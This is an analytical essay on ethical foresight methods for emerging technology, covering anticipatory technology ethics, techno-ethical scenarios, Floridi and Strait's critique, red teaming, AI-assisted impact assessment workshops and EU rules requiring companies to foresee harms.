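Brey defines privacy as people's ability to control access to information about themselves. The widower might be able to delete the conversations in which he told the chatbot secrets, but his sister, whose divorce he described in detail, can't delete them and may not know they exist. In the evaluation stage, the analyst would weigh her privacy against the comfort he gets from a chatbot whose replies draw on his family history. The company might respond by storing such details on his phone instead of its own servers. If it then assigned responsibilities, the designers might have to let users delete their data, the app shop to check ages, and a regulator to limit the sale of the data.

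Brey's checklist would help with much of this, since it includes psychological harm, friendship, trust and several kinds of privacy. But it has no entry for deception, which is arguably the central issue with a product that produces declarations of love. An analyst might or might not think of deception when considering "trust" or "autonomy".

The example is also easier than many real ones, because anyone can picture a person talking to a chatbot. According to Floridi and Strait, Katie Shilton's 2015 study of ATE in practice found that design teams struggle when the technology is infrastructure that ordinary users never see. Such technology is harder to imagine in a social setting, and engineers find it easier to say that an ethical issue is for somebody else to solve. Her title quotes one such response, "That's not an architecture problem!" The engineers who supply the language model to the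 companion company could easily say the same about ethical issues involving the widower.

Shilton also found that teams usually needed a finished prototype before they could begin, and by then they had already built some values into the design. This is a serious problem for a method meant for early use. If the chatbot's makers have already chosen to store every conversation on their servers, a privacy finding will take much more work to act on.

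Floridi and Strait's other criticisms of ATE are less convincing. They say it does not specify clearly where to find its material, but Brey names the sources for each level and the order in which to use them. They also object that European, conservative or Christian values would produce different checklists. Brey himself had suggested such lists as a way to adapt the method to particular purposes.

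### The objection to speculative ethics

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann questioned whether ethicists should be imagining distant technologies at all. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about his argument, illustrates it with molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build products molecule by molecule. An ethicist starts by saying that *if* this is possible, *then* society must prepare for an age of abundance. The need to prepare soon becomes a reason to act now, although nobody has established that the technology is possible. This kind of speculation makes an untested future seem inevitable and takes attention away from current problems.

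Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, later extended the criticism to techno-moral scenarios, another name for TES. He accepts that people should prepare for surprises in the world they know. For example, firefighters train for a plane crash at a nuclear power plant because versions of such accidents have happened before. But he thinks it incoherent to anticipate how mind-reading technology would affect privacy, because the technology depends on breakthroughs nobody has made, and people would have changed in ways nobody can know by the time it arrived. He also thinks it would be paternalistic to judge future people's devices by present values.

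TES is partly an attempt to avoid that last mistake by letting values change. Nordmann would answer that nobody can know the new values either. Both sides rely on history. TES writers find that the same arguments recur from one technology to the next, while Nordmann finds that things never turn out as planned. Both could be right, since people may bring familiar arguments to a technology that nobody foresaw. TES would then be better at predicting the arguments than the devices.

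Roache (2008), in *Ethics, speculation, and values*, answered the original criticism by arguing that avoiding speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. Considering unlikely scenarios can also be worth the money. If a misuse has a 2% chance of happening and would do £500 million of damage, the expected loss is £10 million. Spending £1 million to cut that risk by a fifth would prevent £2 million of damage on average, even though the misuse will probably never happen.

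Nordmann responds that thought experiments are harmless because everyone knows they are imaginary. He has no objection to people imagining a different society and asking whether they would want to live in it, as long as nobody presents it as a coming future. Under that condition, much of TES could still aid debate. It would not help with the cost calculation, which needs a probability estimate, and his doubts about any such estimate for very distant technologies are hard to answer.

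They matter much less for most companies. A product in beta testing is part of the world people already know, so asking how teenagers will use a companion chatbot is more like the firefighters' training than like speculation about mind-reading. But which technologies count as speculative changes over time. In 2012 a chatbot capable of open-ended conversation was speculative, and an ethicist who waited until it was familiar would have missed the chance to influence its early design.

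### How to score an ethical forecast

Checking which methods have made good forecasts could settle some of these arguments, but Floridi and Strait report no accuracy test of any method they review. Brey (2017) described the ethics of emerging technology as still in many ways in its infancy.

Such a test is difficult because people make ethical forecasts partly to prevent what they predict. Suppose an analyst warns that new lending software will turn down creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group, and the bank corrects it before release. The discrimination never happens, so a simple count would treat the forecast as wrong. If the bank had ignored the warning, the same forecast would have counted as a success, so a method could score better by being less useful.

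The analyst can avoid this by making the forecast conditional, saying that this version will discriminate if the bank releases it unchanged. Someone can then test the forecast by running the uncorrected version on past applications. This works for harms that a test can measure, but not for most soft impacts, because no one can observe how attitudes to debt would have developed without the warning.

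ETICA produced a written list of issues, so it is easier to check in retrospect than a private conversation with developers. A checker would need to know both what share of the listed issues arose and what share of the serious issues that arose were on the list. If a list named 20 issues and 12 of them later arose, 60% of its warnings were right. If 30 serious issues arose in all, the list included only 40% of them. Without the second figure, an analyst could get a perfect score by predicting only that information technology would threaten privacy.

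The checker would also have to decide what counts as a match. An analyst who worried in 2012 about companion robots might deserve credit for foreseeing emotional dependence on machines, but perhaps not for foreseeing a text-only companion on a teenager's phone. That difference could matter a great deal to an engineer working on safeguards.

The Dutch scenario needs another kind of test because it was meant to improve debate, which it can do without coming true. Researchers could give the scenario to one group of policymakers and an ordinary briefing to another, then compare which issues each group raised. Most of the period from 2010 to 2030 has passed, so a historian could also compare the scenario with what happened to the rules on medical experiments, but that would be a less fair test because it would judge the scenario as a prediction.

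## Use by technology companies and regulators

Even a method with an excellent forecasting record would not help a company where nobody had the job of using it. This is one of four limits that Floridi and Strait find when companies apply the existing methods:

- Most methods explain how to conduct an inquiry, but not who should be on the team, where it belongs in the company or how a large organisation can repeat the work for many products.
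- The methods leave the choice of ethical framework open. This is hardest for a product sold worldwide, because some communities value privacy or personal autonomy more than others.
- The methods examine a technology without asking which company is developing it.
- They rely on interviews and focus groups, which cost time and money and may reveal trade secrets.

The dating service that Facebook announced in 2018 shows why an ethical analysis should consider who develops a product. A new dating company knows little about its users beyond what they tell it, but Facebook already had information about many people's friends and interests. Floridi and Strait point out that this raised questions about how the service would use data and interact with Facebook's other products. ATE leaves out the developer, but this is fairly easy to correct. Someone using ATE already considers who will use a product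 and where, and could also ask what other products and data the developer has.

Resource needs are a more serious problem, but they vary by method. In *Critical Foresight of Human-Computer Interaction*, Diefenbach, Stoll and Ullrich (2025) reviewed 40 ways to anticipate the harmful effects of technology, 37 of which use qualitative data. In their table, they rate 17 methods as high in resource needs, 12 as medium and 11 as low, though in the text they count only 16 as high and 10 as low. Of the eight methods in the table that Floridi and Strait discuss, seven are rated high and one, TES, is rated medium.

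The cheap methods include sets of cards that prompt designers to think about misuse, and the Futures Wheel, which needs little more than pen and paper. The cost ratings are the reviewers' judgements, not measurements, and a cheap method may miss more. But the ratings suggest that Floridi and Strait made foresight look more expensive than it has to be by choosing the most-cited methods.

### Several ethical theories and one checklist

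Floridi and Strait describe EFA methods as "theory independent", because the methods don't prescribe utilitarianism, duty-based ethics or any other moral theory. But a reviewer who uses a checklist has already decided what counts as a possible harm. Suppose a dating app shows members of one ethnic group to fewer people because its software predicts they will get fewer replies. A utilitarian might approve if the total number of successful matches rises, while someone who believes in equal treatment would object. If the company's checklist covers only privacy, security and fraud, neither will get to consider the case.

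Using several ethical theories helps only if reviewers use them to write the list of issues as well as to judge the issues on it. The company must then decide which issues to act on. Suppose three reviewers with different theories find 15 issues in total but agree on only three. The company could act on all 15, on the three, or on any issue that at least two reviewers raised. Each rule favours some moral views over others, so choosing a rule is itself an ethical decision. Using several theories doesn't resolve the disagreement, but it lets executives see whose objections they are overruling.

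Floridi and Strait propose a regional benchmark, such as the European guidelines, as an alternative. This would settle more of these questions, but it still depends on ethical theory. They also call for research into minimum ethical standards for products.

Companies may also choose whichever standard is easiest to satisfy. *Ethics as a service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021), which Floridi co-wrote, warns that developers can pick the ethical tool whose definition of fairness or transparency suits them best. The paper found most such tools either too flexible to prevent this or too strict to allow for real disagreement about what is right.

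### A method for the individual company

Floridi and Strait propose a foresight method that each company can adapt to its own reputation, products and users. They want to find risks at scale with simulated users and red teaming (deliberately trying to misuse a system or make it fail). They also want foresight to be part of a wider review process with strong support from executives.

That wider process could include publishing anonymised case studies for comment, or asking the public to suggest problems and solutions. Both could bring in outside views without revealing an unreleased product, as could a Delphi study of a whole family of techniques.

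The article gives few details of how this would work. Floridi and Strait criticize existing methods for leaving it unclear who should do the work, but they don't specify who should do it either. They also don't discuss what should happen when the reviewers want to stop a product and the executives want to launch it.

Digital Catapult, a British organisation that works with start-ups, has tried to answer some of these questions. According to Morley and colleagues, its AI ethics framework has four levels:

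1. five broad principles, such as autonomy and justice;
2. seven more specific interpretations, such as "use data responsibly";
3. questions meant to encourage ethical foresight analysis, for which they cite the 2020 article;
4. technical tools, such as software that looks for bias in data.

Digital Catapult encourages companies to use the framework when they decide what to build, while they build it and after release. Members of an independent ethics board support the companies' discussions. Morley and colleagues suggest that such outsiders could sign non-disclosure agreements, which would let them see a company's data and code without making its plans public.

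This is the clearest case of an organisation adopting EFA by name, but Floridi chaired the board that developed the framework, so it isn't an independent endorsement. Morley and colleagues found little evidence that such tools affect how anyone governs AI systems. They warn that companies often treat the tools as a test to pass once and then forget.

### Simulated users and red teaming

Floridi and Strait imagine a company testing a dating app before release. The company trains AI agents on data about known malicious users, lets them attack a private copy of the app, and sees which kinds of abuse get past its rules. It could model a range of ordinary users the same way. In 2020 they hoped generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake examples and another tries to detect them, would make this possible. A developer could now do much of this by telling a language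 model to act as a scammer or a bored teenager.

One of Floridi and Strait's examples does little to support the idea that simulated users can find a product's ethical problems. A team at MIT trained an image-captioning system on Reddit posts, and it produced "psychopathic" captions. This showed how training data can affect a model.

Floridi and Strait concede that a simulation needs a staged environment in which someone can define what counts as passing. They also accept that most situations may involve too many variables and too little data for a reliable simulation.

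The more fundamental limit is that testers must define the result they are looking for. A company can decide that its companion chatbot must never tell a 14-year-old how to self-harm, then run thousands of conversations and count the failures. It can also send identical messages under different names to check whether the chatbot treats some groups worse. But these tests can't show whether a widower will stop seeing his friends after a year of nightly conversations, because a simulated widower has no real friendships. Agents trained on known abusers will also tend to repeat known abuses, much as TES analysts who rely on past disputes may miss new ones.

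Testing before release can also miss rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 50,000. A test of 10,000 independent conversations has about an 18% chance of finding at least one case (1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000). If the released product has five million conversations a day, it would give dangerous advice about 100 times a day.

Outsiders can seldom check how well companies do red teaming. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, cite a review which found that non-disclosure agreements generally hide red-teaming practices. Some researchers have asked whether red teaming is "security theatre", done mainly for show.

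### Foresight at DeepMind

Software that could plan and carry out tasks for its users was still new when Google DeepMind researchers published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024). They argued that waiting for certainty about such assistants would mean intervening too late to be effective. They called their approach "sociotechnical speculative ethics". It is speculative because it concerns products that often don't exist yet, and sociotechnical because it examines the technology, how people interact with it, and the society around them.

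Groups of ethicists, engineers, designers and other specialists each covered part of the subject, and outside experts commented on the work. The researchers organised it around 16 sets of questions about topics such as manipulation, emotional dependence, privacy and unequal access.

Some of the problems Gabriel and colleagues identified would not appear in a test of one assistant with one user. For example, suppose everyone's assistant books tables at four restaurants for Saturday night and cancels three at the last minute. Each user gets more choice, but restaurants are left with empty tables and other diners can't book. Gabriel and colleagues observed that researchers mostly evaluated the model itself, and called for more study of how assistants affect users, one another and society.

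Gabriel and colleagues also partly address the problem of choosing an ethical theory. They wanted assistants to follow principles that result from fair deliberation in society, including laws and social norms. Their approach gives a company a reason not to rely on its own ethicist's preference, but it doesn't help much where society hasn't yet deliberated about a new product.

They acknowledged that the study had probably missed some things because experts had written most of it, and they recommended involving the public and running experiments. The study considered a whole class of products, so it could be done without revealing an unreleased design or delaying a launch. It is therefore weak evidence that a company would let ethical foresight interfere with a product it was about to sell.

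### Scenarios in computing research

Computing researchers also use scenarios. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, searched a large computing library for work published between January 2015 and January 2025. They narrowed 555 records to 59 papers that used scenarios to explore the future of a technology. An average of two such papers appeared each year from 2015 to 2020, but 15 appeared in 2024. Twenty-one of the 59 papers were mainly about AI.

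Only ten papers used scenarios mainly to anticipate threats and risks. Another 22 used them to learn about people's needs and values, 12 to help marginalised groups imagine their own technologies, ten to provoke ethical reflection and five to explore reactions to novel products.

Barnett and colleagues also classified how much influence participants had:

| Level of participation | What participants could do | Papers |
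|---|---|---|
| None | The researchers wrote and judged the scenarios alone | 3 |
| Consult | Rank options or give feedback | 21 |
| Include | Change scenarios that the researchers had started | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help create scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
| Own | Design the process and decide the outcome | 5 |

Non-experts wrote all the scenarios in the five papers at the highest level. In one of these papers, members of an indigenous community in Namibia and Angola walked through their area together and discussed what technology might help them. This suggests people don't need technical training to do this kind of work.

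Barnett and colleagues' review offers little evidence on whether companies do the same. It covers academic papers from one library and lists Floridi and Strait's article among the ethical work outside its scope. It also doesn't test whether any of the scenarios were accurate.

### An experiment with AI-assisted impact assessment

Govers and colleagues tested whether AI could help teams carry out an impact assessment, a documented review of a system's likely benefits, risks and remedies. They first held five workshops with 28 people to design the software. An early version that offered ideas every few minutes annoyed participants, and one called it "patronising". The final version responded only when the team asked. It could give hints, refine ideas, group them and find real incidents involving similar AI systems.

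They then ran ten workshops with 54 other people. Six teams considered a companion chatbot, and four considered a system for monitoring patients and allocating kidneys for transplant. Half the teams on each subject had the AI tool. In each workshop, which lasted 1 hour 45 minutes, the team listed possible impacts, sorted them and proposed ways to reduce the risks.

Teams using the Futures Wheel imagined that the product had become common and repeatedly asked what would happen next. Those using empathy mapping described what a particular person would see, hear, say, do, think and feel. Two of the chatbot teams brainstormed without a set structure and did worse than those that had one.

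Five people from a pool of 90 who worked in law or AI engineering then rated each idea. The participants also rated their own confidence and anxiety. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant difference between teams with and without AI. Govers and colleagues did not test the counts in the first three rows for significance.

| Measure | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
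|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits listed | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations listed | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Plausibility of risks (1–5) | 3.86* | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Probability of risks (1–7) | 4.83* | 4.40 | 4.88 | 4.99 |
| Severity of risks (1–5) | 3.56* | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Uniqueness of risks (1–3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96* | 1.75 |
| Novelty of risks (1–3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
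| Effectiveness of mitigations (1–5) | 3.67* | 3.40 | 3.85* | 3.68 |
| Participants' confidence (1–5) | 3.80* | 3.03 | 1.77 | 2.00 |
| Participants' anxiety (1–5) | 1.77* | 2.47 | 2.71 | 2.81 |

The teams with AI listed 48% more ideas about the chatbot. For the kidney system, the paper's text gives a 22% increase, but the counts in its table amount to 41%. Most of the extra ideas were benefits and mitigations. The number of risks rose by only 20% for the chatbot and about 10% for the kidney system, which is a modest gain for a company that mainly wants to know what could go wrong.

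The quality of the ideas improved more clearly for the chatbot than for the kidney system, where the risks became more specific to the product and the mitigations more effective, but the other risk scores hardly changed and the benefits became less specific. Govers and colleagues think AI helps most when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions. A transplant surgeon or a dialysis patient might have helped the kidney teams more than any software. The tool ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer models have far surpassed, so a current one might do better on specialised subjects.

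Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. The risks the AI suggested were mostly about what the model might do, while people thought more about society and the long term, where soft impacts tend to appear. One participant said the team became less critical of the tool's suggestions when time was short, which is worrying because companies are often short of time before a launch.

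Govers and colleagues count lower anxiety and higher confidence as improvements, which is doubtful. The chatbot teams that used AI listed more risks, and ones that raters considered more severe, yet said they would be more comfortable using the chatbot or recommending it to a friend. They may have felt reassured by mitigations that they had thought of but nobody had built.

The experiment was also small. For the chatbot, it compared three teams with three others, and for the kidney system, two with two others, so one unusually good team could account for much of the difference between groups. The raters judged whether risks seemed plausible, so their ratings don't show whether those risks would occur. Even so, few other studies in this field have compared teams with and without a particular kind of help.

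### What EU law requires companies to foresee

The Ada Lovelace Institute features two later reports by Strait that relate to the 2020 article. One, from 2023, is about public participation in commercial AI labs. The other, from 2024, is about what AI regulators can learn from other high-tech industries.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, now requires some companies to anticipate harm. Under Article 34, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks every year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to fundamental rights, children and people's mental well-being. Because the assessment must be specific to the service, Facebook would have to assess a major new dating feature as part of Facebook, not as if a start-up had made it.

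The AI Act regulates AI systems according to how they are used, and adds separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; most transparency rules |
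| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices |

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and test their models adversarially. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, will require companies to look for reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

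The same regulation introduced the deepfake ban, which took effect in December 2026 and requires developers to consider foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around safeguards. The ban covers systems intended to produce the banned material. It also covers other systems that can foreseeably and repeatably produce it if the developer has not taken adequate precautions, such as filtering requests or training the model to refuse. Developers must also correct failures that people report.

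### Whether the law changes the incentives

Floridi and Strait believed that "no effective EFA process can fully overcome" companies' incentive to launch quickly and keep their plans secret. A legal duty can change that incentive by penalizing companies that launch products without first examining their ethical effects. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, examine models and order changes.

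Suppose a developer with a turnover of €2 billion could spend a month investigating a risk, and the delay would cost €5 million. The largest possible fine is €60 million, so the investigation would save money on average only if it reduced the chance of that fine by more than about 8.3 percentage points. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on how likely the Commission is to discover and punish violations, which it has had the power to do only since August 2026.

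The law also means that a company can no longer keep all its findings from regulators, though it may still keep them from the public. Some companies might respond by writing less down, since a memo predicting a harm is evidence that the company knew about it. But under a test of reasonable foreseeability, failing to look for harms doesn't in itself excuse a company. It may also need records to prove that its safeguards work.

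Legal duties are less effective against harms that lawmakers haven't named. The EU banned "nudification" systems only after their use had become widespread, so the ban didn't lead anyone to foresee the problem. Govers and colleagues classify a companion chatbot as a limited-risk system under the AI Act, which means its main duties concern transparency. The company must tell a widower using the chatbot that he is talking to a machine, but the high-risk rules don't require it to ask whether he still sees his friends.
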